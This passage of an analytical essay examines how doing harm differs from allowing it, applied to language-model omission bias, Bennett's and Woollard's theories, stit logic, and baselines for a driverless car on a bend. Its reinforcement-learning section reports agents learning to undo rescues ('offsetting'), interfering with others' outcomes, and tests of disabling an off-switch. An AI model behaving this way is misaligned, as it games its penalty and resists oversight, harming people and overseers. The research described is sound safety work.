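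In each of the three model families with two sizes, the larger model showed less omission bias. Gemini-2.0-Flash had the lowest rate of omission bias but the highest rate of action bias, so its answers still depended on the default in 29% of cases. Five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, showed omission bias in 6% to 25% of cases. All 13 models are older than the leading systems of late 2026, which may behave differently.

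The selection of cases raised these rates. The eight models in the table averaged 30% on the chosen pairs but only 17% on a random sample of all the usable pairs, so the 30% figure applies to dilemmas on which moral theories disagree, not to moral questions in general.

An earlier study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, used the same kind of reversal. According to Lee and colleagues, it had only 13 pairs of cases and found stronger omission bias in language models than in people. OMIT has many more cases but no human participants, so its results cannot confirm that difference.

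The design leaves some doubt about what the rates measure. Inaction is always the answer "no", so a model that tends to answer "no" regardless of the question would appear to have omission bias. Questions such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", where "yes" means leaving things alone, would distinguish omission bias from a tendency to answer "no". The reversed versions also change more than the default. Lee and colleagues kept bosses and commanders out of them to rule out obedience as a reason for answering "no", but stopping the friend still means overruling someone who has made a decision. A person who thinks that causing harm needs a stronger justification than allowing it could also reasonably answer "no" to both versions when the two outcomes are about equally bad.

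Lee and colleagues also tried four prompts that might reduce the bias. The table shows averages for the eight models.

| Prompt | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Answer, argue for the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
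| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Thinking step by step halved omission bias, but some answer pairs shifted to action bias instead. Of the 517 answer pairs that had shown omission bias, 270 became consistent, 174 stayed the same and 73 changed to answering yes both times. Stating a principle first raised omission bias in Llama-3.1-8B from 49% to 90%, a large exception to the averages.

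The worst results came from the prompt that had the model carry out the reversal test on itself. Lee and colleagues suggest that the two prompts that failed did so because they required a tentative answer first, which the model's later reasoning justified. This is plausible, but they did not try the imagined reversal without a tentative answer. Until someone does, it is safer to give a model the two versions separately and compare the answers than to ask it to imagine the other version.

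## Doing and allowing when no option is inactive

The reversal test compares acting with doing nothing, so it applies only to agents who can do nothing. Some agents don't have that option, such as Foot's tram driver, who is already in charge of a moving tram. A continuous controller, such as the software that steers a self-driving car, issues a command at every time step, and "hold the wheel straight" is itself a command. If the doing/allowing distinction applies to such agents at all, it has to rest on something other than inactivity.

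### Counting the ways an agent could have moved

In *Morality and Consequences*, Bennett (1980) looked for a version of the distinction between doing and allowing that had no moral content. He objected to the contrast between killing and letting die because which label applies can depend on whose job it was to help. He also rejected Jeremy Bentham's idea that negative acts consist in keeping at rest, since a debtor can fail to pay while moving.

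Bennett's alternative starts from all the ways the agent could have moved at the relevant moment. Some of these movements would have led to the outcome *U* and the rest would not. The question is what share of the whole space leads to *U*:

$$s(U)=\frac{\text{size of the set of available movements that lead to } U}{\text{size of the set of all available movements}}$$

If *U* occurs and the share is close to 0, the agent's conduct is *positively relevant* to *U*, which is Bennett's counterpart of doing. If the share is close to 1, the conduct is *negatively relevant*, his counterpart of allowing. (He first wrote "instrumental" and changed the word in Bennett (1983), in *Positive and Negative Relevance*.)

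We can compute the share for the bystander at the switch. Suppose the bystander has one hand on the lever and can push in any horizontal direction with any strength up to a maximum *M*. The lever moves only if the push is within 10 degrees of the right direction and has at least half the maximum strength. The possible pushes form a disc of radius *M*, and those that throw the switch form a 20-degree slice with its inner part removed:

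$$\frac{20}{360}\times\left(1-\frac{1}{4}\right)=\frac{1}{24}\approx 4\%$$

About 4% of the pushes kill the person on the side track, and the other 96% leave the five to die. A bystander who throws the switch is therefore positively relevant to one death, and a bystander who doesn't is negatively relevant to five. This matches the usual classification, although inactivity has no special role in the calculation, where keeping the hand still is one point among the 96%.

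The tram driver's case is harder. If the left half of the controls sends the tram down one track and the right half sends it down the other, both shares are 50%. In *Negation and Abstention*, Bennett accepts that his question has no answer when neither region is much larger than the other. If the tram instead stays on its track unless the driver makes one particular movement, a driver who sits still is only negatively relevant to the five deaths, but Foot and Thomson both say that this driver kills the five.

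### Henry and the dust

Bennett tested his criterion on a case in which staying still triggers the harm. Henry is in a sealed room full of fine metallic dust. If he stays still, some of the dust will settle and close an electric circuit, which in the version Warren Quinn discussed sets off an explosion that kills Bill. Any movement keeps the dust in the air.

Keeping perfectly still takes up almost none of the space of movements available to Henry, so he is positively relevant to Bill's death if he keeps still, but most people think he merely lets Bill die. Quinn added a reversed case, in which a motion detector sets off the explosion if Henry moves. Nearly every available movement now kills Bill, so Henry is only negatively relevant if he waves an arm, yet that looks like killing. The moral judgements also follow the ordinary classification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,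 Quinn thought Henry may keep still in the first case if that is necessary to save five other people, but may not move in the second case even if moving is necessary to save five.

Bennett did not change his verdict on the dust case. He replied that keeping still is, in most real situations, one of the many movements that make no difference, so people assume that it never does. They are less confident of this when they picture someone sitting on the chest of another person, who will suffocate unless the sitter moves.

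Bennett also asked readers to imagine that Henry has a terrible itch and struggles to keep still because he wants the explosion. This feels more like doing, but Bennett admitted that the itch brings in a rival test, which he took from Alan Donagan. Donagan compares the agent's conduct with what would have happened if the agent had exercised no agency, as if asleep or on autopilot. The agent is *passive* toward an outcome that would have occurred anyway and *active* toward one that would not.

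| Conduct | Bennett | Donagan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Henry sits still in comfort, and the dust settles | Positive | Passive |
| Henry sits still despite the itch, and the dust settles | Positive | Active |
| An agent suppresses a spasm that would have kicked a rock into the path of a runaway vehicle | Negative | Active |
| An agent lets a spasm push a parked vehicle toward a cliff | Positive | Passive |

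Bennett concluded that people use both ideas and feel unsure when the two conflict. Donagan's test requires a default trajectory, though not stillness, since a body without agency may twitch. For a machine, someone would have to decide what counts as not exercising agency. Two candidates are switching off the power and repeating the last command, which can give very different trajectories.

### What the share depends on

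Bennett could not simply count movements, because there seem to be infinitely many ways to throw a switch and infinitely many ways not to. He proposed that two descriptions of movement take up equal space if they are equally specific. Drifting north-east at 5 miles per hour and drifting south-west at 7 are equally specific if they have the same margins of error. He then paired each movement that interposes a rock with an "echo", a similar movement that just misses the rock. The echoes take up as much space as the originals but only a tiny part of the region in which the rock stays where it is.

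Woollard shows in *Most Ways I Could Move* that this method can give contradictory results. "He moves his head up" and "he moves his head down" look equally specific, so they should take up equal space. But if we list the bodily movements in more detail, there may be many more ways for the head to end up lower. Pairing doesn't help in an infinite space either, because every real number can be paired with a different number between 0 and 1.

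Woollard's replacement represents a movement by how far each of the agent's *N* muscles has lengthened or contracted at each time. If *f* and *g* are two movements over a period of one unit, the distance between them is:

$$d(f,g)=\sqrt{\sum_{n=1}^{N}\int_0^1\big(f_n(t)-g_n(t)\big)^2\,dt}$$

She then covers each set of movements with balls of radius *r*, each containing every movement closer than *r* to its centre. One set is bigger than another if it needs more balls for every small enough *r*. For the rock, this gives the answer Bennett wanted. The method ranks sets by size but doesn't measure how much bigger one is than another, so it supports "most movements" better than Bennett's "nearly all".

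The method makes the comparison consistent, but someone still has to choose which quantity to measure. Pruss (2020), in *Bennett's positive and negative instrumentality*, considers a person who can move across a floor in any direction at any speed up to *M*. The possible velocities form a disc, and those faster than *M*/2 fill three quarters of its area. Moving fast therefore counts as negative and not moving fast as positive, which Pruss thinks is quite wrong.

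If we measure speed alone, the fast movements make up only half of the range. With the cutoff at 0.6*M*, they fill 64% of the disc but only 40% of the range of speeds, so which side has most of the movements depends on the measure. Bennett could say that neither split is uneven enough to count. But if the cutoff is *M*/10, "moving fast" covers 99% of the disc and 90% of the speeds, so Pruss's odd result holds under both measures. The bystander's result also holds, because the share of pushes that throw the switch is tiny either way, falling from 1/24 to 1/36 when direction and strength are measured separately.

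A short list of options causes more trouble for Bennett's criterion. Woollard mentions an almost paralysed man who can leave his finger where it is, press it down or press it down further. Either press calls a nurse. Since two of his three options lead to the call, Bennett's criterion seems to classify calling the nurse as an omission. Woollard thinks a better account of which movements are possible would solve this. A program with a fixed menu of commands is in the same position, except that its designer wrote the menu. If the designer splits "throw the switch" into "throw it gently" and "throw it hard", the share of options that kill the person on the side track rises from one half to two thirds.

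The space can consist of things other than movements. Bennett compares suing a poor village for a thousand dollars, cancelling a payment of a thousand dollars to it, and never offering the money. Cancelling belongs with suing in the space of movements, because both take a fairly specific movement, but it belongs with not offering in a space of things to do with one's money. Bennett found the second grouping natural but could not turn it into a general rule.

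In a different kind of counterexample, Sassan shoots Victor, but a backup assassin would have shot Victor if Sassan had hesitated. Most of Sassan's available movements lead to Victor's death, so he seems to be only negatively relevant to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a repair by Woollard, which counts the movements that would have made the relevant fact about the agent's behaviour true. Here, that fact is that Sassan shot Victor. Few of his available movements would have made it true, so his conduct counts as positive.

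Bennett thought the distinction he had defined did not matter morally, since a person is no less to blame for a disaster just because most of the alternatives would also have led to it. He thought people care about the distinction because avoiding causing harm is usually less of a burden than preventing it. He compares being banished from Liechtenstein, which leaves a person the rest of the world, with being banished to it. Woollard thinks the distinction does matter morally, but a modeller who wants a program to treat allowed harm more leniently needs a justification other than Bennett's measure.

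### Quinn's rescue train

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defends the doing/allowing distinction. One of his cases has almost the structure of a continuous controller. You are on a train that is hurrying to save five people from death. The train is on automatic control, so it keeps going unless you act. You see a man trapped on the track ahead. You can brake, but by the time he is free it will be too late to save the five. You let the train run on, and it kills him.

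Quinn counts deliberately not stopping the train as *harmful positive agency*, even though you haven't moved. On his account, an agent's relation to a harm is positive if their most direct contribution to it is an action, whether their own or an object's. The train's action counts as your contribution because you control the train and want it to keep going, which is what kills the man. Quinn writes that "by deliberately not stopping it, you do have it continue".

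The relevant intention is that the train keep going. You don't want the man to die, and his death doesn't help the five, so double effect still treats it as a side effect. Quinn makes one kind of intention part of the distinction between doing and allowing. If you had left the brake alone for some unrelated reason and would not have minded someone else stopping the train, he would not count your conduct as a killing.

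The same test distinguishes between two bystanders who leave the switch alone. The first does so to avoid killing the person on the side track. He doesn't need the train to keep going and would be glad if it broke down. The second wants the train to continue along the main track so that a parcel on board will arrive on time. If being able to divert a train counts as controlling it, the second bystander kills the five. Of the encodings in earlier sections, only the planning model could record whether the agent wants an outside event to continue, by including the train's arrival in the goal.

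Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem*, agrees with Quinn that people can do harm through objects while inactive, but argues that control and intention are neither sufficient nor necessary for doing so. Suppose a log is rolling toward my enemy and I could block it with a stone, but I leave it alone because I want him hurt. I may be acting very badly, but I seem only to allow the harm. Now suppose my car skids toward a pedestrian and I am too frightened to swerve. I don't intend the car to continue, but if it hits the pedestrian, I have done harm.

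A defender of Quinn could answer the first case by denying that I control a log merely because I could block it. That is plausible, but then being able to divert a train may not amount to control either, so the defender needs to define control. The skidding car is the more serious problem. Woollard explains it by saying that people treat a car as an extension of its driver's body, so the driver counts as doing whatever the car does.

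Quinn defends the distinction on moral grounds without mentioning inactivity. He argues that if others could injure a person whenever their gain would exceed the person's loss, the person's body would not really be the person's own. He concludes that rights against interference must be stronger than rights to aid. Frances Howard-Snyder objects that many other divisions would also give people some say over their bodies. For example, morality could give priority to rights over the upper half of the body, a strange rule that Quinn's argument doesn't exclude.

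### Belonging, and cars without drivers

Woollard tries to fill that gap with her own theory. She asks whether an unbroken chain of *substantial* facts leads from the agent's behaviour to the harm. A fact is substantial if it is positive in roughly Bennett's sense, or if it goes against what people take for granted. Suppose Bob is racing to hospital with a snakebite. If he pushes a boulder out of his way and it crushes Victor, every link is substantial: Bob pushes, the boulder rolls, and it hits Victor, so Bob does the harm. If the boulder is already rolling and Bob doesn't park his car in its path, his only connection to the death is the absence of his own car, so he merely allows it.

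According to Woollard, the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters because something belongs to a person only if that person has two kinds of protection. My laptop is not mine if anyone may use it whenever they like, or if I must type out strangers' work on it whenever this would help them more than it would burden me. Constraints against doing harm protect people from having others use what belongs to them, and permissions to allow harm protect them from having to use it for others. Both protections have limits, and Woollard accepts that people must sometimes make substantial sacrifices in emergencies.

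These reasons are about human victims and human agents, and a driverless car replaces only the agent. The pedestrian's body still belongs to the pedestrian. But rain that drenches someone violates no right, and a driverless car is somewhere between a person and the rain. Woollard discusses philosophers who place such machines closer to natural disasters, as well as Christian List, who thinks machines could become morally responsible agents. She argues that if the car is not an agent, society may need conventions about who counts as doing what the car does. Society could also decide to treat the car itself as an agent.

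Woollard rejects the view that driverless cars are exempt from constraints against doing harm. A car might be taking a passenger to hospital along a narrow road where a pedestrian is trapped. The passenger will die from the delay if the car stops, but driving on would crush the pedestrian. Woollard thinks the car must stop, and that the simplest explanation is that driving on would be doing harm.

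The number of deaths can't explain this verdict, since one person dies either way. As in the switch case with one person on each track, HERA's version of double effect forbids whichever option the modeller treats as the action and gives "not applicable" for the other. It forbids driving on if "stop" is the null action, but forbids stopping if the null action is "keep driving", which may seem natural for a car already in motion. To get Woollard's verdict, the modeller must already have decided that driving on counts as doing rather than allowing.

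Permissions to allow harm change more. In a case from Geoff Keeling, a motorcyclist is skidding toward a crowd of pedestrians. A driverless car can brake and let the motorcyclist hit and kill them, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, who dies instead. Keeling says it would be too demanding to require the car to intervene. Woollard asks for whom it would be too demanding, assuming that killing the motorcyclist is permissible, the programmers have legal protection and the manoeuvre is technically feasible. An empty car has no body that belongs to it in the relevant way. Its programmers must write a response in any case, and making the car intervene need not take more work than making it brake.

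This seems right, and it means that programmers have no inactive option in these cases either. They choose whether the car will let the motorcyclist skid, just as they choose whether it will accelerate. The usual reason for leniency toward bystanders is that a rescue would take over their bodies or efforts, and this mostly doesn't apply to programmers.

It partly returns when the car has passengers. If the car puts itself in the way of a crash to protect others, it carries its passengers into danger, and they are not the ones making the sacrifice. Woollard observes that a permission to allow harm then becomes a constraint against harming the passengers in a particular way, and that this constraint has elements of double effect. She concludes that people may be negotiating new distinctions for such machines as well as working out how the old ones apply.

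### Refraining in stit logic

A branch of logic called *stit*, short for "sees to it that", defines refraining for agents who always choose something. Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced it in the 1980s. The version below is *deliberative stit*, which John Horty and Belnap set out in 1995.

Time branches, so several *histories*, or complete courses of events, are possible at a moment *m*. The agent's options sort these histories into groups that don't overlap, and every history falls into one of the groups. Whatever happens, then, the agent has taken some option. Let *H*ₘ be the set of all histories through *m*, *K*(*h*) the group that contains the actual history *h*, and |*A*| the set of histories in *H*ₘ that make *A* true. Agent α sees to it that *A* under two conditions:

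$$[\alpha\ \text{dstit}: A]\quad\text{if and only if}\quad K(h)\subseteq |A|\ \text{ and }\ |A|\neq H_m$$

The chosen option must guarantee *A*, and *A* must not have been inevitable. Refraining from seeing to it that *A* is itself something the agent sees to:

$$[\alpha\ \text{dstit}:\neg[\alpha\ \text{dstit}: A]]$$

This formula is true exactly when the agent does not see to it that *A* but had an option that would have seen to it. A person locked in the hut has no option that makes a difference to the switch, and so doesn't refrain from throwing it.

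If nothing except the bystander's choice affects the train, the switch case has two groups of histories:

| Outcome | Agent throws the switch | Agent leaves the switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The five live | Sees to it | Refrains from seeing to it |
| The one dies | Sees to it | Refrains from seeing to it |
| The five die | Refrains from seeing to it | Sees to it |
| The one lives | Refrains from seeing to it | Sees to it |

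The two columns are symmetric. An agent who leaves the switch alone refrains from saving the five and also sees to it that they die, in the same sense that an agent who throws it sees to it that the one dies. If a modeller used the stit operator as the causal relation in double effect, leaving the switch alone would fail proportionality, as "not throwing" does in HERA. Stit therefore defines refraining without a null action, but it doesn't separate doing from allowing. A modeller would have to add that distinction, perhaps with Bennett's measure or Woollard's chains of facts.

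The result also doesn't settle who is to blame. The basic logic doesn't represent what the agent knows or wants, so it doesn't separate refraining from merely omitting. The 2018 rules of Berreby and colleagues don't either. The requirement that a choice guarantee its outcome is also very strict. If there is even a slight possibility that the train's brakes will catch, a bystander who leaves the switch alone no longer sees to it that the five die, even if they do die, though the bystander still refrains from seeing to it that they live.

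Suppose either of two bystanders could divert a train that will otherwise kill five people, and both leave the switch as it is. Neither bystander's choice guarantees the deaths, because the other could still have diverted the train. So neither sees to it that the five die, though each refrains from saving them. The logic can treat the two as a group whose joint choice does guarantee the deaths, but it has no rule for dividing the blame between them.

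## Choosing a baseline for a continuous controller

A moving car has no inactive option, so to decide whether the car did harm or allowed it, a program must compare its driving with some other way of driving. Engineers usually call the point of comparison a *baseline*, which is either a default action or the state that the default action leads to. For a car, at least three baselines could count as "doing nothing": repeating the last command, centring the steering, and braking. The choice of baseline can change whether the same second and a half of driving counts as doing harm or allowing it.

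### A car on a bend

A driverless car is rounding a bend with a radius of 100 m at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. A pedestrian is standing in the middle of its lane, 30 m ahead along the curve. The car is 1.8 m wide and the pedestrian 0.5 m, so they collide if their centres pass within 1.15 m of each other. (To keep the sums short, we ignore the car's length and any delay in its controls.)

If the car repeats its last command, its steering angle and speed stay the same. It follows the bend and hits the pedestrian 1.5 seconds later at 20 m/s.

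If the steering goes to zero, the car leaves the bend in a straight line. After *x* metres, its distance from the lane's centre line is:

$$\sqrt{100^2+x^2}-100$$

This reaches 1 m after about 14 m. The pedestrian stands 100(1 − cos 0.3) ≈ 4.5 m to the side of the straight line, so the car misses them. By then it has left its lane, and what it hits instead depends on whether the outside of the bend has a verge or oncoming traffic.

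If the car stays in its lane and brakes at 6 m/s², its speed when it reaches the pedestrian is:

$$v=\sqrt{20^2-2\times 6\times 30}=\sqrt{40}\approx 6.3\ \text{m/s}$$

The car would need 33 m to stop and has only 30, so it still hits the pedestrian, but with a tenth of the energy it had before braking. This deceleration is hard braking, and *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help, uses the same figure in its formula for avoiding a vehicle that cuts in.

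Now suppose the car simply continues round the bend at 20 m/s.

| Baseline | What happens to the pedestrian under the baseline | What continuing counts as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat the last command | Hit at 20 m/s | Allowing harm |
| Centre the steering | Missed by about 4.5 m | Doing harm |
| Brake at 6 m/s² | Hit at 6.3 m/s | Doing harm |

Under the first baseline, the collision is part of the default trajectory, like the five deaths in the switch case. Under the second, the pedestrian would have been unhurt. Under the third, continuing makes the injury much worse, but a model can represent this only if it includes how hard the impact is. If the model's only variable for the outcome is the two-valued "the pedestrian is hit", braking and continuing have the same result, so continuing again looks like allowing.

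Most people would say that the car ran the pedestrian over, whatever the baseline. The first baseline therefore gives the wrong result. A programmer may adopt it without noticing, because a controller that receives no new command often keeps following the old one.

The other two baselines also have faults. If the baseline is to centre the steering, emergency braking harms the pedestrian, who would otherwise have been untouched, so the program requires a justification for the car's most sensible action. If the baseline is to brake, and a car following too closely would run into the back of this one, that crash is part of the baseline, so the program requires no justification for causing it by braking.

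The meaning of "repeat the last command" also changes from moment to moment. At the entrance to the bend, the last command was to drive straight, so repeating it has the same effect as centring the steering. Once the car has begun to brake, repeating the last command means braking until it stops, so releasing the brake counts as doing harm.

### Fifty commands a second

Suppose the controller issues 50 commands a second, so that ten seconds of driving take 500 steps. The 2018 omission rule of Berreby and colleagues blocks an omission only at the step right after the same omission, so a car that never brakes can omit to brake up to 250 times. At 100 commands a second, the same drive contains up to 500 omissions, so the count measures the controller's command rate rather than the car's behavior.

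The number of cases to check grows much faster for the deletion test in the planning model of Lindner and colleagues. The test replaces any subset of the agent's commands with empty actions and checks whether the harm disappears. With 500 commands there are 2⁵⁰⁰ subsets, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, and doubling the command rate squares that number. To approve a plan, a program has to establish that replacing any one of these subsets would still leave the harm in place.

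Testing commands one at a time would miss the harm, although it would be quicker. The car issues 75 commands in the 1.5 seconds before the collision. Suppose an empty action means driving straight for one step. If an empty action replaces only the first command, the car's heading changes by 0.004 radians, which shifts its path by about 12 cm at the pedestrian. The car still hits the pedestrian. Replacing any later command instead shifts the path even less, so no single command is a but-for cause of the collision. Replacing the first eleven commands shifts the path by about 1.2 m, just enough to miss.

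The result of the deletion test also depends on what an empty action does. In the planning model, an empty action changes no facts. If the modeller stores the steering angle as a fact, skipping a command leaves the angle unchanged and the car keeps turning. All 2⁷⁵ subsets then end in the same collision, so continuing passes the test. If the modeller stores only the car's position and heading and lets each command turn the car slightly, skipping a command sends the car straight on for 40 cm, and continuing fails. The modeller therefore sets the baseline by choosing which facts to store, even when making that choice for another reason.

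A modeller could instead reapply the baseline at each step. The program then compares switching to the baseline now with switching after following the bend for one more step.

| Baseline | Effect of following the bend for one more step |
| --- | --- |
| Repeat the last command | None at any step |
| Centre the steering | The 38th command turns a miss into a hit, and the other 74 change neither |
| Brake at 6 m/s² | Every command raises the speed of impact, by 0.37 m/s at the first step and 0.12 m/s at the last |

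In the middle row, the car does harm only for the fiftieth of a second in which it passes a point about 15 m from the pedestrian, which is strange because its driving doesn't change there. Before that point, the car could still miss the pedestrian by driving straight, so following the bend for one more step does no harm. After it, the car would hit the pedestrian even if it drove straight, so continuing only allows the collision.

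Braking works better as a baseline here. The 75 small increases add up to 13.7 m/s, the difference between hitting the pedestrian at 6.3 m/s and at 20 m/s, so the step-by-step comparison agrees with a single comparison at the start.

### Grouping commands into manoeuvres

A program, like a human driver, can justify its driving in units longer than a fiftieth of a second. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles, separates "operational" functions, such as steering to stay in a lane, from "tactical" functions, such as choosing a lane or overtaking. Operational functions take milliseconds and tactical functions take seconds. If a modeller treats each tactical choice as one action, ten seconds of driving might contain four actions, and the deletion test would then cover only 16 subsets.

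This seems the right scale for moral evaluation, but the grouping determines several things in advance, including what remains when the program deletes a manoeuvre. Deleting "brake to a stop" naturally leaves the car following its lane, which is the first baseline on the bend. If "follow the lane" is also a manoeuvre that the program can delete, the modeller has to specify what the car does instead.

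Where a manoeuvre begins and ends also affects which action a collision is attributed to. In the United Nations regulation, a lane change *procedure* begins when the indicator comes on and ends when it goes off. The lane change *manoeuvre* is the shorter part from when a front tyre crosses the lane marking until the rear wheels are fully across. Suppose the car, with its indicator on, drifts toward the marking and clips a motorcyclist riding along the line. The collision happens during the procedure but before the manoeuvre. A program would therefore attribute it to the lane change if it tests procedures, but to the preceding lane keeping if it tests manoeuvres.

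A manoeuvre's definition can include an intention. The same regulation defines an emergency manoeuvre partly by its purpose of avoiding or mitigating a collision. If a modeller classifies a swerve as an emergency manoeuvre, the program already assigns it a good end, which leaves little for the intention condition of double effect to test. The number of manoeuvres on the list also affects Bennett's measure, since splitting one manoeuvre into two changes the share of options that lead to harm.

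### Baselines for side effects

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards, have studied baselines for a different purpose. They want to keep an agent from doing damage that its reward doesn't mention, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

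$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *d* measures how far the actual state *s* is from a baseline state *s*′, and β weights the penalty. They compare three baseline states.

The *starting state* is the world as it was when the agent began. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer, and the agent only has to reach a goal square. If the customer eats the sushi, the world irreversibly departs from its starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. They call this *interference*.

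The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent leaves the dish alone. But in a second test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. With several ways of measuring deviation, the agent learned to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, a behavior called *offsetting*. An agent with no penalty almost always left the rescued vase alone.

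The *stepwise inaction* baseline compares the current state with the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at the latest step but otherwise acted as it did. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase and has no reason to put it back. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced this baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant in a revision of their paper.

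A single step is often too short to reveal an effect. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. Both papers therefore use *inaction rollouts*, which simulate doing nothing for many more steps, once from the actual state and once from the baseline state. The step-by-step comparison on the bend worked this way.

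Turner and colleagues measure deviation by what the agent could still achieve:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i}\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

Each *i* is an extra goal, which can be random. *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent could collect for that goal, with later rewards discounted, if it performed *a* now and pursued the goal as well as possible afterwards. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. They tested three baselines on five small grids:

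| Test: the agent should avoid | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling its off-switch | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Rescuing a vase and then putting it back | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |

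The agents in the table had a model that could simulate the future perfectly. A version that learned without such a model failed the off-switch test because a one-step comparison missed most of the effect of disabling the switch.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

In these grids, an agent that does nothing stays in its square. Krakovna and colleagues define doing nothing as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. This is harmless for a robot standing on a factory floor but, as they point out, not for a car on a winding road. The car would crash at any point if the agent did nothing, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Rollouts introduce this problem because they simulate many steps of doing nothing. Switching off a controller for a fiftieth of a second does very little, but over many such steps the car leaves the road.

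On the bend, stepwise inaction has a worse result. If doing nothing means repeating the last command, running the pedestrian over incurs no penalty. Turner and colleagues count it as an advantage that "not acting incurs zero penalty". Braking is penalized because their formula counts every change in what the agent can achieve, including changes for the better. They chose this so that an agent would not gain by disabling its off-switch. The pallet test also favors inaction, since the agent loses marks for stopping an object that is moving toward a person. The pallet is presumably a delivery, but the penalty does not distinguish a delivery from a runaway train. A bystander trained this way would throw the switch only if the reward for saving lives were large.

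The inaction baseline fails over longer periods. Suppose the agent takes over a car that is already moving. If it had done nothing from then on, the car would have left the road at the first bend and injured its passengers, so the baseline includes their injuries for the rest of the trip. If the penalty counts improvements as well as losses, the passengers' safety counts as a deviation, just as the rescued vase did, and an agent that had already collected its reward for arriving could reduce its penalty by injuring them. Krakovna and colleagues mention another definition of inaction, in which the system is never switched on. In that baseline the car stays parked and the passengers stay safe, but offsetting remains possible, for example if the trip takes someone to hospital who would otherwise have died.

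A starting-state baseline avoids these errors because it doesn't depend on what inaction leads to. The pedestrian was unhurt when the trip began, so hitting them is a deviation whatever the controller would have done by default. But this baseline also gives the car a reason to interfere by preventing irreversible changes that are other people's business. And if the penalty measures only whether the car can get back to the starting state, it gives the car no reason to brake. The car can't undo an injury from a collision at either 6.3 m/s or 20 m/s, so the penalty is at its maximum in both cases.

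Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better baseline for the car, although they expect it to be hard to define for tasks in general. It would fix the coffee problem, because a car that follows the road spills nothing by default. On the bend, however, following the road kills or injures the pedestrian. So the baseline would have to include stopping for people, and it would then describe a competent driver instead of an absence of action.

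Later work has mostly kept the stepwise baseline or left the choice open. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts stepwise inaction for the reasons Turner and colleagues gave, but penalises only changes for the worse. That would remove the penalty for braking on the bend, but there would still be no penalty for running the pedestrian over.

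*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) restates the method of Turner and colleagues with a "distinguished baseline action" that need not be inaction. It also adjusts the weight of the penalty during use, to limit how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. With the original penalty, a heavier weight can't correct a bad baseline, because the baseline action's penalty is zero at any weight. Raising the weight only pushes the agent harder toward that action. Li and colleagues likewise leave the reference action to the user. If a carmaker took it from the previous version of its software, the baseline would include that version's faults.

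*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a different baseline, which Kosoy proposed in 2021 for agents that can hand any decision to a human. The baseline is the expected performance of an agent that hands over every decision. This gives "doing nothing" a sensible meaning when a competent person is ready to take control, but nobody can take over a driverless car 1.5 seconds before a collision.

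### Stopping as an engineered default

Road-vehicle rules specify what a car must do when its driver doesn't take control. Under the United Nations regulation on lane keeping, the system first prompts the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, or if the system or the vehicle fails severely, the car performs a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, a procedure for reducing danger in traffic. The European Commission calls this a "minimal risk manoeuvre" and defines its end point, the *minimal risk condition*, as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash.

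*Minimal risk condition* (2023), a definition from the British standards body BSI, says that the form of a minimal risk condition depends heavily on where and when the system is designed to operate. SAE, an engineering society whose J3016 standard defines the levels of driving automation, applies the term when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term ambiguous and explains it as where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped.

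This fallback is a default in that designers choose it in advance for situations where normal driving can't continue. It isn't a null action, since the car may have to steer, brake and cross several lanes to reach a safe place. A lane-keeping system that drives faster than 60 km/h, like the car on the bend, must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre.

The rules also let the fallback impose more risk on other drivers than ordinary driving may. In a regular lane change, the car must not make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3 m/s², unless more specific traffic rules apply. In a minimum risk manoeuvre, it need only aim to keep that braking below 3.7 m/s². If it is heading for the hard shoulder or a slower lane, the gap can shrink from one second to half a second. The regulators evidently recognise that the fallback can cause harm, but they accept more risk for the drivers behind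 because a car that can no longer drive itself is dangerous too.

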